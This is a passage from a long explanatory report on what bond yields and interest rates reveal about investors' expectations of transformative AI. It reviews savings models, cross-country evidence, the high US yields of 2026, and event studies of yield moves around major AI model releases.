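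Research on the long decline in real interest rates suggests why transformative AI might not raise them. In *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline in the Real Interest Rate*, a shrinking class of shareholders owns more and more of the capital. Their consumption becomes more volatile because they bear more of the economy's risk, so they buy safe bonds. Workers also buy bonds, because their wages have become less stable. Real rates fall even though the supply of safe assets has not changed. If AI had the same effect, it would undercut the argument by Chow and colleagues that rich investors would push rates up by spending their future wealth early. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, explains the high prices of AI stocks by a related gap in markets, investors' inability to buy shares in private AI capital.

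### Gains that the rich save

Rates could also fall if rich people simply save most of what AI brings them. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, divides the population into workers, who own nothing and spend their wages, and capitalists, who enjoy being wealthy as well as spending. Once the economy has settled down, capitalists' consumption is constant, and the interest rate is:

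R = ρ / (1 + θW)

W is the capitalists' wealth, and θ (theta) measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If θ is zero, the interest rate equals ρ however rich they are. If ρ is 4 per cent and θW is 1, the rate is 2 per cent. If their wealth then triples, the rate falls to 1 per cent.

AI makes capitalists richer because data centres do work that firms would otherwise pay people to do. Firms add ordinary capital alongside the AI, so the return on capital stays constant for a long stretch as they build more. Capitalists accept lower and lower returns as their wealth grows. Past a certain threshold, the economy therefore keeps accumulating capital until it reaches limits on data, power or firms' ability to absorb AI. Workers get higher wages but a smaller share of income.

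An economy that starts with little AI capital reaches the threshold only if investors are too optimistic for a time and overvalue capital. The high valuations encourage firms to invest, and capitalists cut their own consumption to fund the investment. Interest rates rise during this period. If the optimism lasts until capital has passed the threshold, the new capital remains after share prices fall, and interest rates settle below where they began. If the optimism fades too soon, the economy falls back toward its starting point.

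Caballero did not calibrate the model to data, so it gives no estimate of how far rates would fall. The low rates also apply to an economy that has become permanently larger and then stopped growing. In the full equation, growth in capitalists' consumption raises the interest rate, as in the Ramsey rule. If AI kept the economy growing at 30 per cent a year, the wish to hold wealth would have to be very strong to offset this effect.

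Andrews and Farboodi list this channel as one possible reason yields fall on good AI news, and Caballero interprets their results the same way. But the investment boom comes first, so forward rates for the next few years should rise while those for distant years fall. After the model releases that forecasters took as good news, Andrews and Farboodi found that real yields fell most on short-term bonds, which is hard to reconcile with a boom that raises rates at first.

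Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that surging investment in data centres is already pushing rates up, though lower investment in housing offsets this for now. In theory, good news about future productivity can also lower rates. If firms cannot undo an investment, the news may lead them to wait, which reduces the demand for loans. Companies building data centres are not waiting, but other firms may be holding back until they know what AI can do.

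### Safer government debt

The models discussed so far treat government bonds as risk-free. In practice, a government could default or let inflation reduce the real value of its debt. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI could reduce both risks by improving the public finances.

The argument starts with a rule of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government collects $572 billion less in revenue, but mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth should likewise raise revenue much more than mandatory spending. Rising incomes push households into higher tax brackets, while spending on Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes, depends mainly on how many people turn 65. Social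 Security pensions follow wages slowly, because once a retiree starts to claim, her payments rise only with prices.

Kung and colleagues treat the government's debt as a claim on its future surpluses. They let real interest rates rise with growth, as standard theory predicts, and find that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth raises the value of that claim by 1.3 trillion dollars, on debt with a market value of 32.1 trillion. If rates did not rise, the gain would be 2.5 trillion, so the rise in rates removes about half of the benefit. With an extra half-point of growth, debt would be near 124 per cent of GDP in 2055 instead of 172 per cent.

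Their estimate of the effect on yields is less reliable. They say in one passage that an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower yields by 70 basis points, and in another that it would lower them by 101. They also give two figures, 1.07 and 1.53 per cent, for how much revenue rises when GDP rises by 1 per cent. About 39 of the 101 basis points come from lower expected inflation, which would not lower real yields. Another 44 come from a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. The remaining 17 or so come from what investors will pay for the convenience of owning Treasuries.

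The main risk to this argument, according to the paper, is Congress, which cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 and used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. AI might also weaken the link between growth and revenue if it replaced wages with more lightly taxed profits. And because a bond never pays more than it promises, further growth cannot make an inflation-linked bond any safer once investors are sure the government will repay in full. The fiscal channel could therefore hide the effect of a modest boost to growth, but not the increase of 15 percentage points or more in real rates that the Ramsey rule typically predicts for explosive growth.

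If AI news made the US government a safer borrower, insurance against its default should become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern around model releases in the price of five-year credit default swaps, which provide that insurance. If only the government had become safer, the gap between yields on company bonds and Treasuries should also have widened after good AI news, but it did not. Neither test is conclusive, because default swaps do not cover losses from inflation and good news about AI may make companies safer as well.

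### Better goods and the value of a dollar

In an objection published on Marginal Revolution in January 2025, Nicholas Decker distinguishes between growth that produces more goods and growth that produces better ones. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI mainly improves quality while prices stay the same, he argues, a dollar will bring more enjoyment in the future than it does today, so people will save more and interest rates will fall.

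When better quality is equivalent to greater quantity, it lowers interest rates only if γ is below 1. Suppose a television that is twice as good is worth as much to its owner as two ordinary ones. Her dollar buys twice as much television, but she values each extra unit less because she already has twice as much. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel and interest rates do not change. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her, and rates rise.

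Decker's argument is stronger for goods that nobody can buy today at any price. Someone who expects a treatment that adds decades of healthy life to go on sale in 2045 has a reason to save for it, however rich she will be by then. If such goods raise the value of an extra dollar by n per cent a year at any given level of consumption, the Ramsey rule becomes:

r = ρ + γg − n

With growth of 30 per cent and γ at 1, n would also have to be 30 per cent to keep the interest rate at ρ, which means new goods would have to double the usefulness of a dollar about every 28 months. A commenter on the post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argued that new goods have slowed but not reversed the fall in the value of extra consumption as people get richer. The commenter guessed that most investors who expected an AI boom would also expect an extra dollar to matter less to them. If the guess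 is right, we still cannot calculate investors' beliefs directly from yields because of Decker's point, but low yields are some evidence that most investors do not expect AGI soon.

### Telling the explanations apart

A fall in yields alone does not favour any of these mechanisms over the others, and breaking the fall into its components is of limited help. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the investment firm PIMCO attributes about half of the decline in long-term yields around model releases to smaller term premia. Safer government debt would reduce those premia, but so would worried workers or shareholders buying long bonds, or firms postponing investment.

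None of these models explains why yields would stay low if investors thought humanity would probably die out, because precautionary savers, rich capitalists and people waiting for new goods all expect to be alive to spend their money. For futures in which people survive, the best chance of telling the mechanisms apart is to look at saving, investment and other prices alongside safe yields.

| Mechanism | Predicted move in safe yields | What else should happen |
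|---|---|---|
| Widely shared growth, as in the Ramsey rule | Up | Households save less or borrow more |
| Precautionary saving | Down, if people fear becoming poor | Households save more, and pay more for insurance against a slump |
| Competition for AI labour | Up | Households save much more, and the return on capital falls below the safe rate |
| Gains go to investors in risky assets | Slightly down | The equity premium widens, and bondholders' consumption lags behind shareholders' |
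| Rich households save their gains | Up during the investment boom, lower afterwards | Near-term forward rates rise while distant ones fall; wages rise but workers' share of income shrinks |
| Safer government debt | Down for Treasuries | Insurance against US default gets cheaper, and Treasury yields fall relative to those of equally safe private borrowers |
| New and better goods | Flat or down | People save more even if their jobs and incomes are secure |
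| Firms wait before investing | Down | Business investment falls |

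## What the level of long-term interest rates shows

Economists can infer expectations about AI from the level of interest rates only if real rates rise when people expect faster growth. The Ramsey rule predicts that they do, but researchers who have tested this against data have reached opposite conclusions.

### Do rates rise when forecasters expect more growth?

Chow and colleagues tested the rule with surveys by Consensus Economics, a firm that collects predictions from professional forecasters in 89 countries. Several times a year, the forecasters say how fast they expect the economy to grow and prices to rise over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues compared each country's expected growth with its ten-year real interest rate from about the same time.

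They measured the real rate in two ways. They used the yields on inflation-linked bonds for the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and ten other countries. For a wider group, they subtracted the inflation the forecasters expected from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds. They then estimated how many percentage points the real rate rises when expected growth rises by one point. If the simple Ramsey rule holds, this number is γ.

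| What they compared | GDP growth, inflation-linked bonds | Consumption growth, inflation-linked bonds | GDP growth, ordinary bonds | Consumption growth, ordinary bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

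All the estimates are positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates based on changes more than those based on levels, because a constant error in measuring a country's real rate cancels out when they compare two dates. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53, so an extra percentage point of expected growth is associated with a real rate about half a point higher. At that slope, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 per cent would add about 15 percentage points to ten-year real rates.

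That calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, because nobody has observed what happens to interest rates when expected growth rises by 28 percentage points. To reduce noise, Chow and colleagues dropped every case in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, though they report that the estimates stay positive and mostly significant with those cases included.

Their correction for the risk of government default also seems too large. They subtract the full yearly probability of default from the yield, even though they assume that bondholders would lose only 40 per cent of their money in a default. The correction is therefore about two and a half times the expected loss. The results remain significant when Chow and colleagues instead subtract the price of default insurance, which is closer to the right amount.

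Changes in expected growth also account for only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in changes in real rates, depending on the comparison. An economist who saw real rates rise by a percentage point would therefore have little reason to attribute the rise to expected growth in particular.

The comparisons also cannot show whether higher expected growth causes higher real rates. When a country recovers from a financial crisis, forecasters expect more growth and the central bank raises interest rates, so the two may rise together even if neither causes the other. Chow and colleagues planned to address this by studying announcements of new patents. A valuable patent gives people a reason to expect more growth, but it has little to do with the central bank or with fears of default. If real rates rose after such announcements, higher expected growth would be the likely cause. In their November 2023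 draft, they state that patent announcements raise both future growth and real interest rates, but in place of estimates they give only the note "In progress". The December 2024 abstract of *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* claims that growth expectations cause higher real rates, and cites the cross-country data on rates and expectations.

Chow and colleagues also found that in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real yields at the end of a year were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. If the ten-year pattern held, the US yield of 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022 would imply growth of 2.6 per cent a year over the following decade, and the British yield of −0.2 per cent would imply 0.7 per cent a year. Chow and colleagues warn readers not to take these predictions seriously. Their US yield data begin in 1999, so by 2022 only four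 year-ends had twenty years of growth after them, and those four periods overlap almost completely. An ageing population could also have lowered both growth and interest rates, even if investors had not foreseen slower growth.

### Longer histories, weaker links

Economists who use longer histories have found much less support for the rule. Hamilton and colleagues (2016) concluded that the connection between trend growth and the real policy rate in the US was far weaker than most people believed. Borio and colleagues (2017) studied 19 countries back to 1870 and found that the usual influences on saving and investment, including growth, fitted real rates in some periods but not over the whole history. Lunsford and West (2019) used US data that mostly began in 1890 and found that real rates moved with the age of the population but did not rise with productivity growth. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing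 (2024) followed long-term rates over seven centuries and found a slow decline that neither productivity nor population explained convincingly.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the real rate. The US first issued inflation-linked bonds in 1997, so anyone studying earlier periods has to estimate what inflation people expected. The usual method is to project past inflation forward, but Chow and colleagues object that this works badly when inflation is changing direction. In September 2023, US prices were 3.7 per cent higher than a year before, but professional forecasters expected inflation of only 2.7 per cent, so the usual method would have put the real rate one percentage point too low.

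Errors like this make a link harder to detect, but they would not turn a positive link into a negative one unless the errors moved with growth. Poor measures of expected growth are a bigger problem because they pull the estimated link towards zero. There were no surveys of forecasters in 1890, and even modern surveys can lag behind changes in growth. According to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026), the information technology boom was well under way by 1995, but US professional forecasters did not raise their productivity forecasts until 2000. If investors noticed the boom before the forecasters did, comparing interest rates with the survey would understate how strongly rates respond to growth.

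Old government bonds were also much riskier than modern ones. Schmelzing's estimates of real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect this is because lenders feared default. A long decline in default risk could therefore look like a decline in the safe real rate. Some of the disagreement may also come from mixing short and long periods, since high rates tend to coincide with low growth in the short run.

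Chow and colleagues have better measurements, but most of them cover only the last thirty years or so, when growth never changed sharply. The seven-century record includes the industrial revolution, one of the events used to define transformative AI. Growth in income per person rose from almost nothing to between 1 and 2 per cent a year, yet real rates drifted down. At a slope of 0.5, that acceleration should have raised real rates by at most one percentage point over more than a century. Safer governments or more patient savers could easily have offset a rise that small, but not one of 15 points. The historical evidence is therefore compatible with a large response to explosive growth, but it gives little reason to think that economists could detect from interest rates an AI boom that added a point or two to growth.

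### Fear of nuclear war

The other half of the theory is that people who expect to die save less. Evidence on this comes mainly from studies of individuals, such as the Malawian households and carriers of the Huntington's gene described earlier. Research on nuclear war is the closest economists have come to studying fear of a catastrophe that would kill almost everyone at once.

Researchers have compared fear of nuclear war with saving in three ways. In 1990, Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod surveyed 431 Americans about their savings and how likely they thought nuclear war was. Other studies compared the US private saving rate through the Cold War with opinion polls about nuclear war and with the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to disaster. Slemrod also compared saving rates across 19 rich countries in the 1980s.

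In their November 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues report that greater fear goes with more saving in the US but less across countries. They probably reversed the US result. Russett and Slemrod titled their 1993 article *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, so they evidently found that people saved more as the danger receded. The Doomsday Clock may have caused the confusion, because it counts minutes to midnight and a higher number means less danger. If the US result was reversed, all three comparisons fit the theory, as Chow and colleagues originally claimed in their online post.

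The evidence is still weak. People who expect nuclear war may differ from other people in income, age or temperament, and US saving changed during the Cold War for many reasons unrelated to nuclear war. Nineteen countries are too few to separate the effect of fear from other causes of differences in national saving. Chow and colleagues also don't estimate how much a given increase in fear changes saving, which an economist would need to know to calculate an effect on interest rates.

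Two studies of share prices during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 show that investors notice such dangers. One found that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles, as judged by intelligence assessments that were then secret. The other used daily prices from the US, Canada and Mexico and concluded that investors saw only a very small risk of nuclear war. Investors who think a catastrophe is very unlikely would hardly change their saving, so the calm in 1962 is poor evidence of how investors would act if they thought extinction was likely.

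### Reading the low rates of 2023

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that low long-term real interest rates meant either that transformative AI was far off or that markets were wrong. Its subtitle made the firmer claim that markets were not expecting such AI within 30 years.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) used the same evidence to argue that AI was far off. It called the one-year real rate of 1.2 per cent in May 2023 "utterly at odds" with artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, within 20 years. But a one-year loan made then would be repaid in 2024, too early for its rate to reflect much about AI expected in the 2030s, and the central bank strongly influences that rate. The 30-year real rate, which the same paper puts at 1.6 per cent, is more relevant.

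Even that rate conflicts with some forecasts but not others. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was about 2059. Someone who bought a 30-year bond in 2023 could agree with that date and still think such AI would probably arrive after the bond matured in 2053. Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI, as of 2022, was 2040. Someone who agreed with Cotra should have given transformative AI at least an even chance of arriving before the bond matured. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, that belief would add at least 2.3 percentage points to the yield.

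We can't tell whether the yield already included those 2.3 points without knowing what it would have been without AI. The table therefore tries several assumptions about the yield without AI and shows the probability of transformative AI within 30 years under each. It uses the formula from the worked example, which assumes that money becomes worthless once transformative AI arrives. The probabilities are given first for the May 2023 yield and then for the 2.97 per cent at which the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds in August 2026.

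| Assumed 30-year real yield without AI | Chance of AI implied by 1.6% (May 2023) | Chance of AI implied by 2.97% (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6% | 48% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 52% |
| 1.5% | 3% | 36% |
| 2.5% | None | 13% |
| 3.0% | None | None |

The top row uses the yield from the end of 2021, which Richter attributes to heavy buying by the Federal Reserve, so it is a poor guide to normal conditions. The bottom row uses the yield without AI from the worked example. By assuming a yield between these two, economists can get almost any answer up to 66 per cent.

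The dilemma remains for people who are nearly certain that AI is coming. A 90 per cent chance of AI within 30 years would add 7.7 percentage points to the yield, and no plausible assumption about the yield without AI can reconcile that increase with the actual yield. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* objects that rates would stay low until tens of millions of people had changed how much they save. A later section discusses this argument about traders.

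By 2026 Halperin was drawing a narrower conclusion. In his March interview with the Mercatus Center, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He thought investors therefore could not be very confident that growth would reach 30 per cent in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even the next twenty. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5 per cent growth, which would be faster than in the best years of the 1990s.

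### Why yields were so high in 2026

Yields on ordinary US Treasury bonds rose during the year. *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (More, 2026) reports that on 3 December the 10-year bond yielded 5.06 per cent and the 30-year bond 5.40 per cent. *10-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.92%* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives a range of 4.6 to 5.3 per cent for the 10-year yield that autumn. If investors still expected inflation of about 2.15 per cent, as bond prices implied in July, the 30-year real yield in early December was about 3.25 per cent, which is higher than every assumption in the table.

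The 10-year US Treasury yield had risen by 99 basis points in a year, according to *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), an article on the German financial site Aktiencheck. A 9 per cent chance that money would become worthless within ten years could raise a real yield by that much. AI could therefore explain the whole rise in principle, even if nobody believed that it was likely to transform the economy soon. But most of the other explanations have better evidence.

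**Inflation, oil and the Federal Reserve.** Yields in early December moved with ordinary economic news. Another Aktiencheck article, *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), attributes a rise in yields on 2 December to strong economic data, higher oil prices and the expectation that the Federal Reserve would keep raising interest rates. Traders were certain of a quarter-point increase the following week. Yields fell the next day as oil dropped below 95 dollars a barrel. Economists had expected the economy to gain 90,000 jobs in November, but the government reported on 4 December that it had lost 6,000. The 10-year yield then fell by almost 9 basis points (*US-Staatsanleihen*, 2026).

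Yields on shorter bonds also suggest that the Federal Reserve was the main influence. On 3 December the two-year bond yielded 4.85 per cent, only about half a point less than the 30-year. If we treat each bond as making a single payment, the forward rate was about 5.1 per cent for years two to ten and 5.6 per cent for years ten to thirty. If investors expected no transformative AI in the first ten years, and AI explained the whole difference between those two rates, they would give it only about a 9 per cent chance of arriving in the following twenty. The figure could be lower, because investors usually want extra return on longer bonds. It could also be higher if they expected the Federal Reserve to defeat inflation and cut rates in the 2030s, because without AI distant forward rates would then have been lower than near ones.

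**Government deficits.** A government that borrows more has to offer lenders a higher return. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimate how much this contributed to the rise in the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Four estimates of this rate based on bond prices rose by an average of 116 basis points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

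Christensen and Rudebusch listed 52 events that changed the outlook for US deficits, such as election results and official estimates of what a new law would cost. They added up the changes in the natural rate from the day before each event to the day after. The total was 23 basis points, about a fifth of the rise. They chose the events generously, so they think this is near the upper end of what deficits contributed. But investors may also have grown worried about the debt gradually, on days without any of these events, and the method would miss that.

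The same calculation gives a fall of 28 basis points around releases of AI models, which the next section examines, and a fall of 23 around Federal Reserve meetings. On all other days combined, then, the natural rate rose by more than its overall increase. Christensen and Rudebusch call this a puzzle and suggest looking for global causes, such as trade barriers, exporting countries buying fewer Western assets, and investment in clean energy, because natural rates seem to have risen in many countries. Their data end before most of the 99-point increase in the year to December 2026.

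Halperin thinks that borrowing to build data centres is probably raising interest rates already, and mentions a bond issue by Meta of about 27 billion dollars. Aktiencheck reports an estimate by the credit-rating agency Fitch that non-financial companies with good credit ratings sold about 940 billion dollars of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, 33 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. These companies compete with the government for the same lenders. Horwich adds that people who have grown richer from AI shares are spending more, and that AI is pushing up some prices.

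AI is causing this pressure on rates, but it is weak evidence that investors expect AI to transform the economy. Meta has to believe that its data centres will make money, and the buyers of its bonds only have to believe that Meta will repay them. Both could believe this while expecting AI to be about as important as the internet. A belief in transformative AI would raise rates further by making people less willing to save.

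**Faster growth.** Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in February 2026 that he had modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate in 2025 because of higher productivity. He expects AI to increase investment and to make households save less in anticipation of higher wages. By contrast, Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will lower costs so much that the Federal Reserve can keep interest rates lower without causing inflation.

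Professional forecasters had barely changed their expectations by May 2026. According to Econbrowser, they expected productivity to grow by 1.8 per cent a year and real interest rates to be 1.7 per cent. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, compares current rates with those of the 1990s boom, when output per hour grew by 3.6 per cent a year for about eight years, up from 1.7 per cent before. He concludes that even after the rise in yields, real rates in August 2026 were lower than they should be if a lasting boom like that one was on the way, let alone an industrial revolution.

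Some investors may have feared that AI would cause a slump instead. In February 2026, Citrini published an essay imagining the US in June 2028, after companies had replaced office workers with AI and consumer spending had collapsed. It spread widely, and some commentators blamed it for a fall in the stock market. A collapse in spending would normally lower interest rates, so investors who believed this scenario and those who expected an AI boom would have pushed yields in opposite directions. Halperin doubted the story because somebody has to receive and spend the income from everything the economy produces.

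### What else affects very long yields

A 30-year yield combines the average short-term rate investors expect over thirty years with the term premium, the extra return they want for holding a long bond. If investors worry more about unpredictable interest rates, the term premium rises and raises the yield, even if their expectations about growth and AI haven't changed.

Economists estimate the premium with models of how bonds of different lengths move together, assuming that nobody can make a riskless profit by trading one bond against another. The models use past data to project short-term rates and treat the rest of the yield as the premium. All four models that Christensen and Rudebusch use show a rise in the natural rate of about one percentage point since 2020 or 2021, but their estimates of its level differ by about a point. A one-point error in estimating the 30-year yield without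 AI is as large as the effect of a 26 per cent chance of AI within thirty years.

Deficit news affected the 10-year yield on ordinary bonds mostly through near-term interest rates, expected inflation and premiums. The yield rose by a total of 65 basis points around the 52 deficit events, while the estimates of the natural rate rose by an average of only 18 basis points over the whole period since 2020.

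Using the natural rate to look for expectations of AI creates different problems. Christensen and Rudebusch measure it as the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years from now, so their measure would miss expectations of AI arriving in the 2040s. The models are also fitted to data from decades in which nothing like transformative AI happened. If investors began to expect something unprecedented, a model might attribute part of the resulting rise in yields to the term premium, and subtracting the premium would then remove evidence of that expectation.

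Heavy demand from pension funds also lowers the yields on long inflation-linked bonds, whatever investors think about AI. A fund that has promised decades of pensions that rise with inflation can protect itself by buying these bonds. It may buy them even when the yield is very poor, because it cares more about meeting its promises than about the return. Economists often use this demand to explain why British inflation-linked bonds have yielded so little. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real yield was 1.8 percentage points lower in Britain than in the US. Extinction would affect both countries equally and an AI boom would probably reach both, so most of the gap must have come from something other than expectations about AI.

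Few bonds have maturities beyond thirty years. The longest US inflation-linked bonds mature after thirty years, and the Federal Reserve's estimates of real yields, which Chow and colleagues used, stop at twenty years. Britain has issued inflation-linked bonds of around fifty years, but even its 25-year real yields go back only to 1998, which was too little history for Chow and colleagues to compare with later growth. Anyone who expects transformative AI in the 2060s therefore has almost no bonds with which to trade on that belief.

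Some economists have looked at housing instead. In Britain, some homes sell on leases of 999 years and others on leases of about a century. The price difference between otherwise similar homes is what buyers will pay for the years after the shorter lease ends. If they thought humanity would probably be extinct by then, they should pay hardly more for the long lease. But land might become extremely valuable after an AI boom, because AI could replace workers without creating more land. A buyer who expected either a boom or extinction might therefore pay the usual price for the longer lease.

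## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

Economists cannot learn much about expectations of AI from the level of a long-term yield, because they do not know what the yield would be without AI. They can instead use an event study, which measures how prices change around the dates when news arrived. An ageing population, demand from pension funds and a large public debt all affect the 30-year yield, but they hardly change in a month. If the yield drops in the weeks around the release of a powerful AI model, these factors are unlikely to be the reason.

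Other news in the same weeks, such as a Federal Reserve meeting or poor employment figures, might explain a change in yields around a release. Researchers therefore average over many releases, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. Suppose a yield rises or falls by 5 basis points at random every trading day. After 30 trading days it will typically be about 27 basis points from where it began, which could easily hide an effect of AI. The average change over 30 separate 30-day periods will typically be only about 5 basis points from zero, so an average fall of 10 would be noticeable. With 60-day periods, the typical figure rises to about 7, and an average fall of 10 could more easily be luck.

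An event study measures changes in investors' beliefs, so it cannot show how likely they thought transformative AI was before the release. In the earlier worked example, the 30-year yield falls by about 3 basis points if investors cut the chance of transformative AI from 2 per cent to 1, and by 5 to 6 basis points if they cut it from 40 per cent to 39. A small fall in yields is compatible with either starting belief. If a model performs exactly as investors expected, its release should not move yields.

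### Thirty releases from four laboratories

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The series begins on 30 November 2022 with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and ends on 11 December 2025 with GPT-5.2. Andrews and Farboodi chose the four laboratories whose models ranked highest most consistently on Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025.

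The study tracks yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and again from 30 before to 30 after. The windows start early because some outsiders see a model before the public does. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. The windows extend past the release because investors may take time to work out what a model means. For example, Nvidia's shares plunged on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

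Releases are so frequent that their windows overlap, and an average trading day falls inside about two of the longer windows. On 25 February 2025, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been out for one trading day and GPT-4.5 was two trading days away. A simple average would count that day's full change in yields for both releases.

Because the windows around neighbouring releases can overlap, Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to estimate the typical change in yields on each day of the window, such as one day after a release or two days before. The regression treats the change on any date as the sum of the typical changes that apply to it. Adding the estimates across the window gives the total change around a release. The method assumes that yields respond to every release in the same way and that the effects of neighbouring releases add together. Andrews and Farboodi consider this imperfect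 but better than ignoring the overlap.

### Two ways to test for luck

Thirty events are too few for the usual statistical formulas, so Andrews and Farboodi use a permutation test, which compares the real result with results from randomly chosen trading days. They draw a random set of days, with as many in each calendar year as there were real releases, and rerun the regression on it. They do this 5,000 times. If 2 per cent of the random sets show a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.04, because the test doubles the figure to allow for equally unusual rises. A low p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce such a large change.

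The permutation test assumes that release dates are random within each year, which would be wrong if one laboratory rushed out a model because a rival had just released one. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the real release dates and their clustering, and shifting the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If yields fall much more around releases in the real data than in the shifted data, chance is an unlikely explanation.

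This test assumes that changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out the eight dates after 7 July 2025.

They test bonds of many maturities, and with enough tests, at least one result is likely to look significant by chance. To correct for this, they also calculate a single p-value for all the ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds together.

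### Yields fell, mainly when forecasters got good news

In a simple average across model releases, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. The evidence is strongest for bonds with maturities of five to twenty years, and both ordinary and inflation-linked yields fell. Standard theory predicts that yields should rise if the releases led investors to expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction.

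To judge what people might have learned from each release, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive. Over the 15 trading days on each side of a release, the median forecast moved earlier in 17 cases and later in 13. The table gives the corrected p-values for all the releases and for each group. The last row is for a test of whether yields fell more when the forecast moved earlier by a larger amount.

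| Releases and test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier, time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later, time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rank correlation with the forecast | 0.003 | 0.441 |

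For all the releases together, only one of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it comes from the shorter window, whereas Andrews and Farboodi prefer the longer one. A reader with no reason to favour either window can correct for testing both by doubling the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 for all the releases in the permutation test and 0.014 for the 17 that brought the forecast forward. The result for those 17 is much stronger, but it depends on using Metaculus to sort the releases.

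The two groups may not differ as much as the table suggests. With only 13 releases in the second group, a real fall in yields could have gone undetected. Andrews and Farboodi also used a more direct comparison, the rank correlation. They ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then measured how well the two rankings matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning none. With the shorter window, the correlation was 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds. With the longer one, it dropped to 0.17 and 0.22, which could easily be luck.

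Yields did not rise around the other 13 releases, although disappointing news about AI should raise them if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were good news in other respects. On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Their estimate rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the first group of releases and 0.5 points around these 13. This is thin evidence, because the estimate had passed 95 per cent by the autumn of 2023 and could hardly rise further. It did not change around nine of the 13 supposedly disappointing releases.

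Yields on the bonds of financially sound companies also fell around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward. Around the other 13, investors demanded a larger premium for lending to companies instead of the government. Treasury trading volume was not unusual around either group.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use. This is a little surprising, because lower interest rates normally raise share prices. But share prices swing so widely that a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of thirty releases.

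### Could something else have lowered yields?

Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. If the releases caused the fall, information about them must have reached traders two or three weeks early, which is longer than METR had to test GPT-4.5 before its release. Testers would also have had to pass on what they knew to people who trade enough government bonds to move a very large market. Traders could instead have heard rumours, as laboratories often hint at upcoming models. Still, we would also expect to see such an early fall if something unrelated to AI had lowered yields.

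The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1, may have caused some of the fall in yields, because investors tend to buy government bonds in a banking crisis. To check whether a few such coincidences explained the result, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out each release, each pair and each set of three in turn. The falls around the 17 good-news releases never disappeared, but they were no longer statistically significant when certain pairs or sets of three were left out.

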